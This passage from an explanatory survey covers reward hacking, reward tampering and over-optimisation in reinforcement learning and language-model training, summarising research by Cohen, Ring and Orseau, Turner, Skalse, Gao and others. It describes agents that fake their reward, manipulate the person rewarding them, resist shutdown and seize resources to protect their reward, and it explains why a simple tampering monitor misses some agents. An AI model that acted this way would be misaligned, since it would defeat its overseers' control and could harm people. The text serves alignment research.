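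A monitoring program could detect tampering in the grid by recalculating the reward with the installed function and comparing the result with the reward the agent observed. For the tampering agent, it would calculate 1 but find an observed reward of 3. The two values would match for the agent that protects its initial reward (both 2) and for the agent with the mistaken update (both 3), so the program would not alert the engineer to either. To catch those two agents, it would have to calculate the intended reward, which nobody has written down.

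The observed rewards would mislead an engineer who used them to compare the four agents. The agent that does the job has the lowest observed reward, and the two that collect everything have the highest.

Testing the reward function on many possible inputs could reveal a fault, but only if someone thinks of the right inputs. Soares recounts an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) in which an algorithm had to develop an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, it used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a test on an abstract model of the board, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator, because the model would have included only the features people considered relevant and left out the nearby machines.

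## Would a perfectly specified reward remove the reason to tamper?

A designer who found exactly the right reward would still have to deliver it to the agent, and the agent might have reason to interfere with the delivery. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* about an agent that learns its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward because they are pleased with something in the world, the agent may conclude that its goal is to receive the reward, and no later observation can prove that conclusion wrong.

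### A box that is always right

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can write down an accurate model of the whole world for the agent, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the reward.

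Two models could explain the agent's past rewards. In the distal (faraway) model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal (nearby) model, it equals the number in the camera's view. Both models fit every reward the agent has received, as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. But an agent that maximises the number on the box has to improve the world, while one that maximises the number in the camera's view only has to control that view.

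The agent can run an experiment to find out which model is right. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1 and discards the distal model. The implemented reward still equals the intended reward of 0.4, so the whole error of 0.6 arises between the box and the agent.

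Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", because it implies that a designer could avoid the problem by specifying the reward correctly. He thinks the boat race example can also suggest that the designers only needed to think harder.

An interviewer asks Cohen whether designers could cover the camera a few times during training and mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the mark must also reach the agent through something physical, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which still fits the data. Enough complications of this kind might make the agent dismiss the proximal model altogether, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

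An agent that plans with a reward function already in its code, as in the designs of Everitt and colleagues, does not have to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. Cohen argues in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, that such an agent could still tamper with the function's inputs, and that Everitt and colleagues' remedy for this works only if the agent already knows its environment. The second claim may be too strong, since a reward based on the agent's beliefs can use a learned model of the environment if the reward function can interpret that model.

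### What the argument assumes

Cohen and his co-authors derive their conclusion from six assumptions about a very advanced agent that plans over the long term:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
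4. It can test the two models against each other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four give the agent a reason to run the experiment, after which it adopts the proximal model. The other two make this dangerous, because they imply that the agent could take control of anything that might interrupt its reward, including people.

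Cohen's essay offers his deliberately optimistic guesses at how likely each assumption is to fail for the most advanced agents if their developers make no effort to avoid these assumptions. He gives a 10 percent chance that assumption 1 fails for at least 5 percent of these agents, a 5 percent chance that assumption 6 fails for at least 1 percent, and a 15 percent chance that assumption 5 fails for at least 10 percent. He is less sure of the other three, giving a 40 percent chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40 percent, a 25 percent chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35 percent, and a 30 percent chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30 percent.

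Whether Assumption 3 holds depends heavily on the agent's task. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and records who won", so the program would probably never consider the second idea. An agent that does economically useful work has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Assumption 3 requires the agent only to take that model seriously enough to test it, not to favour it.

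Assumption 4 fails most easily for short-sighted agents. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards may not want to give up one of them for an experiment, and an agent that has stopped learning can't use the result. Assumption 2 fails for a pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed. It keeps many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. For almost any unprecedented plan, at least one model will predict a bad outcome, so the agent avoids such plans.

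### Four agents with a delusion box

Another argument uses the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave the box to four idealised agents that choose actions by the same rule and differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
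| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward over a fixed number of future steps | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it will know about its environment at a distant future time | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent gives itself the maximum reward, however well its designer chose the original one.

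The goal-seeking agent uses the box as a shortcut. The value of reaching its goal halves with each step of delay, so reaching it in ten steps is worth 1/1,024. If the agent could use the box to fake the observations it needs in three steps, success would be worth 1/8. It would then try the box even if it thought the box had only a 1 percent chance of existing, because the break-even probability is 1/128, or about 0.8 percent.

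The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show a simple sequence, since the real world might surprise it. The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason not to do this. It wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it would learn nothing about the world outside the box from observations it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. They could not prove all of their results, so they present them as statements supported by arguments. A knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box because false observations cannot satisfy its goal, but that goal may not suit its designer. Most designers want something other than knowledge, such as a clean office or a cured patient, and an agent that cares only about learning may have no reason to provide it.

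### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Both arguments start from the assumption that an agent trained with reward will try to get more of it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that this is usually false. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He does not expect ordinary training to produce such an agent.

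He argues that reward works by changing the agent. Imagine that a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as a tendency to grab anything it recognises as rubbish. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so it has no motive to seize the button. It may even avoid pressing it, because doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

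Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours agents that seek the goal or red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim.

Turner later added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would kill everyone and then control its own reward forever, but he does not believe that real training produces anything like AIXI. Ring and Orseau modelled their agents closely on AIXI, so if Turner is right, their results may have little relevance to trained systems.

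Turner also grants that if an agent presses the button by accident early in training, it will become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. In Kumar and colleagues' simulator, the standard agent could reach the blocks that stored its reward, and it learned to tamper with them.

Cohen's main reply concerns tasks in which the agent has to discover the goal. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, can do well only by treating the score as evidence of what to do, testing ideas about what raises the score, and acting on the results. That amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. An agent that has learned this strategy can apply it to other tasks.

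He also rejects the comparison with evolution, because evolution is slow and can test traits only in living organisms. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for evolution to adapt people to them, whereas a learning program with a model of the world could practise for such a situation before it arose.

Others dispute how widely Turner's claim applies. The LessWrong post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. But Steve Byrnes had made part of Turner's point earlier. Turner quotes his remark that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if reinforcement learning agents planned to maximise future reward. Turner thinks many experts actually believe this.

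Turner and Cohen partly describe the same agent in different words. Turner would say that a chess program wants to win, while Cohen would say that it is convinced reward comes only from winning, and so violates assumption 3. They do disagree about how often advanced agents will be like that chess program. This may differ for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had not analysed that case in 2022.

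If Turner is right, there is much less reason to expect tampering. But his collaborator Quintin Pope points out that an AI might still want to control the button, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values.

The objection offers no similar reassurance about misspecification. If the reward is given for the wrong behaviour, training will strengthen that behaviour whether or not the agent cares about reward, so the boat will still learn to circle the lagoon. The objection also means that a correct reward does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. An agent that always received the right reward for reaching the goal might have learned to seek red objects instead. Turner concludes that designers should study what training produces in the agent instead of looking for an objective that is safe to maximise.

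### Would a tampering agent be harmless?

An agent that can give itself the maximum reward might just stop working, like the rats that kept pressing the button and forgot to eat. Ring and Orseau's first set of agents is the closest example. Nothing can damage or switch off these agents, so they lose nothing by using the box and have no need to defend it. They would be useless to their designers, but perhaps not dangerous.

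Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the code can change only into a "simpleton" that always makes the box show a reward of 0. The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its code stays intact, so maximising reward means surviving. It can fake the reward without blocking other information, so it can keep watching for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they blind themselves. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

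Cohen expects an advanced agent to go much further to protect its reward. If more resources could cut the risk of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would use them, since using energy doesn't lower its reward unless a designer adds a penalty. It might prepare to deflect comets. It would then compete with people for energy and could leave none for growing food, according to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford summary of the research.

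One of Cohen's interviewers suggests that the agent could more easily edit its own code to keep the reward at its maximum. Cohen replies that people might notice and shut the agent down the next day, so it would need control of its surroundings as well. He also doubts that a weaker agent would attempt a smaller takeover, because anything that looked bad would get it switched off.

The two pictures differ mainly in how far ahead the agent looks and whether anyone can stop it. Take an agent that gives itself a reward of 1 per step but has a 1 percent chance at each step of being shut down for good. It can remove this risk by giving up two steps of reward. Over five steps, it can expect a total of about 4.85 if it leaves the risk in place and 3 if it removes it. Over 10,000 steps, it can expect only about 99 with the risk and 9,998 if it removes it. An agent that looks far ahead therefore has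 a strong reason to secure its reward, if it can.

Tampering can also remove a restraint that a good reward would have provided. Cohen imagines a person who types in how satisfied she is. An agent that believes its reward depends on her satisfaction has a reason not to seize power, because that would upset her. That reason disappears if the agent believes its reward depends on what gets typed, and it would then benefit from taking over the keyboard.

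Cohen proposes limiting the damage by sealing the agent in a room with the person who gives the rewards, and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent could still manipulate that person into giving rewards it had not earned. But it would have no reason to plan for anything after she left, and any attempt to affect the outside world before then would end the session.

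## How much harm can a wrong reward do when tampering is impossible?

When the reward process is secure, any harm the reward causes comes from the difference between the implemented reward function and the intended reward. Researchers usually call these the proxy reward and the true reward. In their experiments, they choose both, train the agent on the proxy alone, and use the true reward only to check the result.

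In theory, the harm has no general upper limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), as summarised by Skalse and colleagues, studied proxies that depend on only some of the features that matter. They found that optimising such a proxy can push the true reward arbitrarily low if each feature brings diminishing returns and each further gain requires giving up more than the last.

### Proxies that can never mislead

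Skalse and colleagues asked what conditions a proxy reward must meet so that increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable if no such change exists. A change that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

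A proxy can rank every single action correctly and still fail this test. Suppose an agent makes one choice among three actions.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 10 |
| Always B | 2 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C with equal probability | 1.5 | 5 |

Both rewards rank A first, B second and C last. But if the agent switches from an even mix of A and C to always choosing B, its proxy reward rises from 1.5 to 2 while its true reward falls from 5 to 1.

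The proxy's error is in the spacing between the rewards. Under the true reward, B is worth as much as a 10 percent chance of A with C otherwise, but under the proxy it is worth as much as a two-thirds chance. Any gamble between A and C in which the probability of A is between those two figures is therefore better than B but scores lower under the proxy. If the proxy gives A a reward of 3 and C a reward of 0, it must give B exactly 0.3 to avoid this problem.

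Skalse and colleagues prove that this strictness is general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and an agent that may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. A pair of reward functions is then unhackable in only two cases. Either one of them is trivial, so that every policy earns the same expected return under it, or the two put all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward, but the theorem allows both.)

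The proof rests on the fact that a policy's expected return is linear in its visit counts. A visit count is the expected number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state, with later visits counting for less if the designer discounts the future. The return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

where F(s, a) is the visit count under policy π. The policy determines the counts, and the reward function supplies only the weights.

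In the example with three actions, the visit counts are the probabilities of A, B and C. All the possible mixes form a triangle with one action at each corner. Because the return is linear, mixes with equal return lie on parallel straight lines across the triangle. If the proxy's lines and the true reward's lines run at different angles, then from any point inside the triangle the agent can move in some direction that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This is impossible only if the two sets of lines coincide and both rewards increase in the same direction, in which case they order every mix identically. The same argument applies to longer tasks, which have more dimensions.

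An agent that cannot randomise has only finitely many policies in such an environment, so the theorem no longer applies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set of policies always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two policies differ in their visit counts. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the robot cannot randomise, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot can randomise, the first proxy is hackable too. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 under the proxy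 and 1.9 under the true reward.

Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy does not help, because the theorem covers those too. In the first example, choosing A nine times in ten and C otherwise earns 2.7 under the proxy reward and 9 under the true reward. Choosing A eight times in ten and B otherwise raises the proxy reward to 2.8 but lowers the true reward to 8.2.

The loss from that last mistake is only 0.8, and an agent that finds the policy with the highest proxy reward will always choose A, which is also the best policy by the true reward. Hackability makes harm possible, but the harm may be unlikely or small. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A pair counts as hackable even if the only misranked policies are complex ones with high true reward and low proxy reward, which an agent is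 unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

The theorem still has a practical consequence for designers who hope to reward a robot for one job without encoding everything else people value. If the reward for the job is a proxy for those broader values, the two rewards form a hackable pair, so safety has to come from limiting which policies the robot can reach or how strongly it optimises.

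### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a less demanding definition. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour, which they call the base policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking, in their sense, occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

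A base policy that chooses A, B and C equally often earns 1.67 under the proxy reward and 3.67 under the true reward, and the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.81. An agent that switches from this policy to always choosing B has hacked the reward, because its true reward drops to 1. But always choosing A maximises the proxy and earns more true reward than the base policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the proxy itself hackable, although Skalse and colleagues would.

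Their definition leads to a guarantee:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's visit frequencies have moved from the base policy's. It is the average ratio of new to old frequency across state-action pairs, weighted by how often the new policy visits each pair, minus 1. The guarantee covers only policies that never do anything the base policy would never do.

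Always choosing A or always choosing B makes that action three times as frequent as before, so χ² is 2 in each case and the square-root term subtracts about 0.82 from the proxy gain. For A, the proxy gain is 1.07 standard deviations, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.41. For B, the proxy gain is only 0.27, so the formula doesn't guarantee a true gain, and the true reward actually falls by 0.59.

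A designer can therefore train the agent to maximise

proxy return − λ × √χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

Penalising the agent for moving away from the base policy is a form of regularisation. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be, and a perfect correlation would require none. Nobody can calculate the correlation r without the true reward, so the designer has to estimate it or try several values of λ. The theorem shows that the true reward has gone up if the right-hand side of the guarantee is above zero, but it doesn't show that the agent can improve on the base policy.

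### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimisation, using an agent called a quantiliser. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives her example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. If the agent looks for the most profitable plan, it may find one that causes a crash. A quantiliser instead starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a human trader might try, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top share q, which the designer sets at, say, 10 percent.

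Picking from the top share q of plans makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, its expected value can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose one human plan in a million would crash the market. A quantiliser that draws from the top 1 percent will choose such a plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000, even if all the crash plans get the highest proxy scores.

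This reasoning assumes that the base distribution is safe enough for 1/q times its harm to be tolerable. If 1 percent of the human plans were harmful and the proxy ranked exactly those highest, the same quantiliser would choose only harmful plans. The bound also weakens over a series of choices. If an agent draws from the top half ten times in a row, a particular sequence can become 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as under the base distribution.

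A smaller q makes the agent more capable but also riskier. The LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* describes the choice of q as a matter of risk tolerance.

Quantilisation and regularisation both help most when the proxy's errors are on unusual behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a model small enough to calculate exactly, in which the base policy earns a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates outputs that the base policy rarely produces. Optimising it raised the true reward to about 0.67 before stronger optimisation lowered it to 0.40, while a restricted family of policies ended at 0.60. The second proxy makes its largest error on an output that the base policy often produces, so staying close to that policy gave no protection. The true reward fell from the start, and even the restricted family reached a policy with a true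 reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

In the first systematic experiments, agents could act only inside a simulator, and the researchers computed the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxy rewards for four environments: road traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and a patient with diabetes. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy.

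They sorted the faults into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. With a wrong ontology, it uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as speed in place of commuting time. With a wrong scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sudden change |
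|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Counts health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
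| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontology | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, including one of the four with misweighted proxies and three of the four with proxies that used the wrong quantity. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the count depends on what the researchers varied. The count comes mainly from experiments that made the agents larger. When the researchers instead trained an agent for longer on the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

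The clearest failure happened where a side road joins a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slightly slowed the highway traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped cars never finished their commutes.

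Pan and colleagues found four such jumps, which they call phase transitions. In each, a more capable agent adopts a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally and had little warning of what a larger network would do.

How bad the other cases are depends on which true reward one chooses. In the epidemic, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It did badly only on the political cost of imposing restrictions before people could see many infections. In the diabetes simulator, the larger agent lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the expected cost for a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, and by that measure the safer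 treatment was worse. Laidlaw and colleagues later used a diabetes simulator with the roles reversed, so that the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy mainly measured the cost of insulin.

In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated even under the fully trained agent's behaviour, so poor correlation was not the usual cause. Only the speed proxy at the merge was negatively correlated with the true reward.

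Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing an agent's action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted agent. The detector that did best on the epidemic task scored 88 percent, where chance is 50 percent, but only 57 percent on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

### Keeping the agent close to a base policy

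Laidlaw and colleagues tested their χ² penalty on traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations, and on a chatbot whose reward came from a reward model. They compared it with the penalty chatbot developers usually apply, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from their starting point by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. A response that has become 100 times as likely contributes about 100 to χ² but only 4.6 to the KL divergence, so χ² discourages extreme departures much more strongly.

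The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure for a trained agent is the median of five runs.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on visit frequencies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
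| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent did about 25 times worse than the simulated human drivers it started from. Both penalties prevented a collapse of that size. They differed most for diabetes, where an agent can give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its action probabilities but lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visit frequencies increases when glucose reaches these unusual levels. A chatbot that answers a single prompt has no such drift, so penalising its actions is equivalent to penalising its visit frequencies.

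These results use the best of the penalty strengths the researchers tried, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know it would have to choose the strength some other way. The epidemic agent also achieved little of the possible improvement, because the base policy's behaviour was far from the best available.

### Loopholes in a frozen reward model

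A reward model learned from feedback can contain loopholes that nobody wrote into it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the scores. An annotator watched pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from up to 6,800 of these choices and from an expert player's demonstrations. In most experiments, a program replaced the annotator and judged the clips by the real score. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so the network couldn't infer the reward from it.

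The reward model normally kept learning while the agent trained. In a separate test, the researchers took the reward model from their most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because it learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model, which raised the predicted reward and lowered the real score.

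Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen feedback. With continuing feedback, the true score sometimes dropped for a while, especially when the judgements contained errors. Continuing feedback relies on annotators recognising an exploit in a clip of less than two seconds, which is easier in an Atari game than in most work people would want from an agent.

Real annotators also introduced errors. To encourage exploration, some preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call reward pits, places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour because the reward model rewarded it.

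### Measuring over-optimisation

The Atari results showed that a proxy's score and the true score can diverge, but not how far an agent can safely optimise before they do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels.

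They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

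best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000.

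Two separate effects make the gold score fall short of the proxy score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus random noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then be only 1 point above average on the gold score, on average, because half of the excess is noise. Such noise makes the proxy overestimate the improvement, but it can't lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as much longer ones.

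Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the language model being trained, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger model gained less because it started from a better position. In the simulator experiments, by contrast, Pan and colleagues found that larger agents often exploited the proxy more. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so their results do not settle how capability affects over-optimisation in general.

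A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, which means the penalty doesn't make the proxy more accurate. This is compatible with the chatbot results of Laidlaw and colleagues, where a penalty prevented the collapse that came with unlimited optimisation.

### Later tests of the same curve

Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the quality of these models, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers, also rises and then falls. It also reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

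Developers have also begun to score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a model trained on medical questions with such a reward. On a harder set of health questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72 percent and the gold score had fallen below its peak. For a model trained on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

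Sometimes true performance hardly rises at all. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Its proxy reward climbed during training, while its answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words.

The damage began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 percent, while the approximate KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01. Gao and colleagues had warned that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence, and that KL divergence should not be used to compare different optimisation methods. A low divergence is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from over-optimisation.

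The most direct revision concerns the amount of feedback. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but could not fit a clean formula to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

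σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all the possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This ceiling holds however cleverly the designer uses the comparisons.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, more optimisation could still improve the result. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Extra data raises the limit very slowly. If pM grows from 1,000 to 1 million, the most the agent can gain rises from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations, an increase of less than 40 percent for a thousand times as much feedback. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that a formula of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

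Collecting new feedback during training, as Ibarz and colleagues did, should raise the gold score further. If the designer splits a run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a fresh reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions, including that α and β stay the same across stages, and did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each round.

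Every experiment that uses a gold model treats it as a stand-in for what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their measurements therefore omit a second source of error, the difference between people's recorded judgements and their actual intentions. The gold model may also be an unreliable standard. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their own "true" reward model for comparison because they had found that an agent could exploit that model too, with enough optimisation.

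## Can the agent learn the intended reward instead of being given one?

If a designer cannot write down the intended reward, the agent might be able to infer it from evidence, such as the rewards it receives, what people do, or which outcomes they prefer. An agent that succeeded would avoid both misspecification and tampering, because it would pursue the right goal and gain nothing from falsifying evidence. But the agent can learn from evidence only if it knows how that evidence relates to the intended reward, and the designer has to supply much of that knowledge.

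### Opposite rewards, identical observations

Everitt and colleagues (2017) study this problem with a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, in which the agent knows neither the true reward function, Ṙ, nor the corruption function, C. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

observed reward in state s = C_s(Ṙ(s))

Corruption can differ from state to state. When the household robot is in the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is, but in the kitchen C leaves the reward unchanged.

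Regret measures how much true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for an agent that knew both the true reward function and the corruption function. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem states that if the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function is C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward there is

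C′_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

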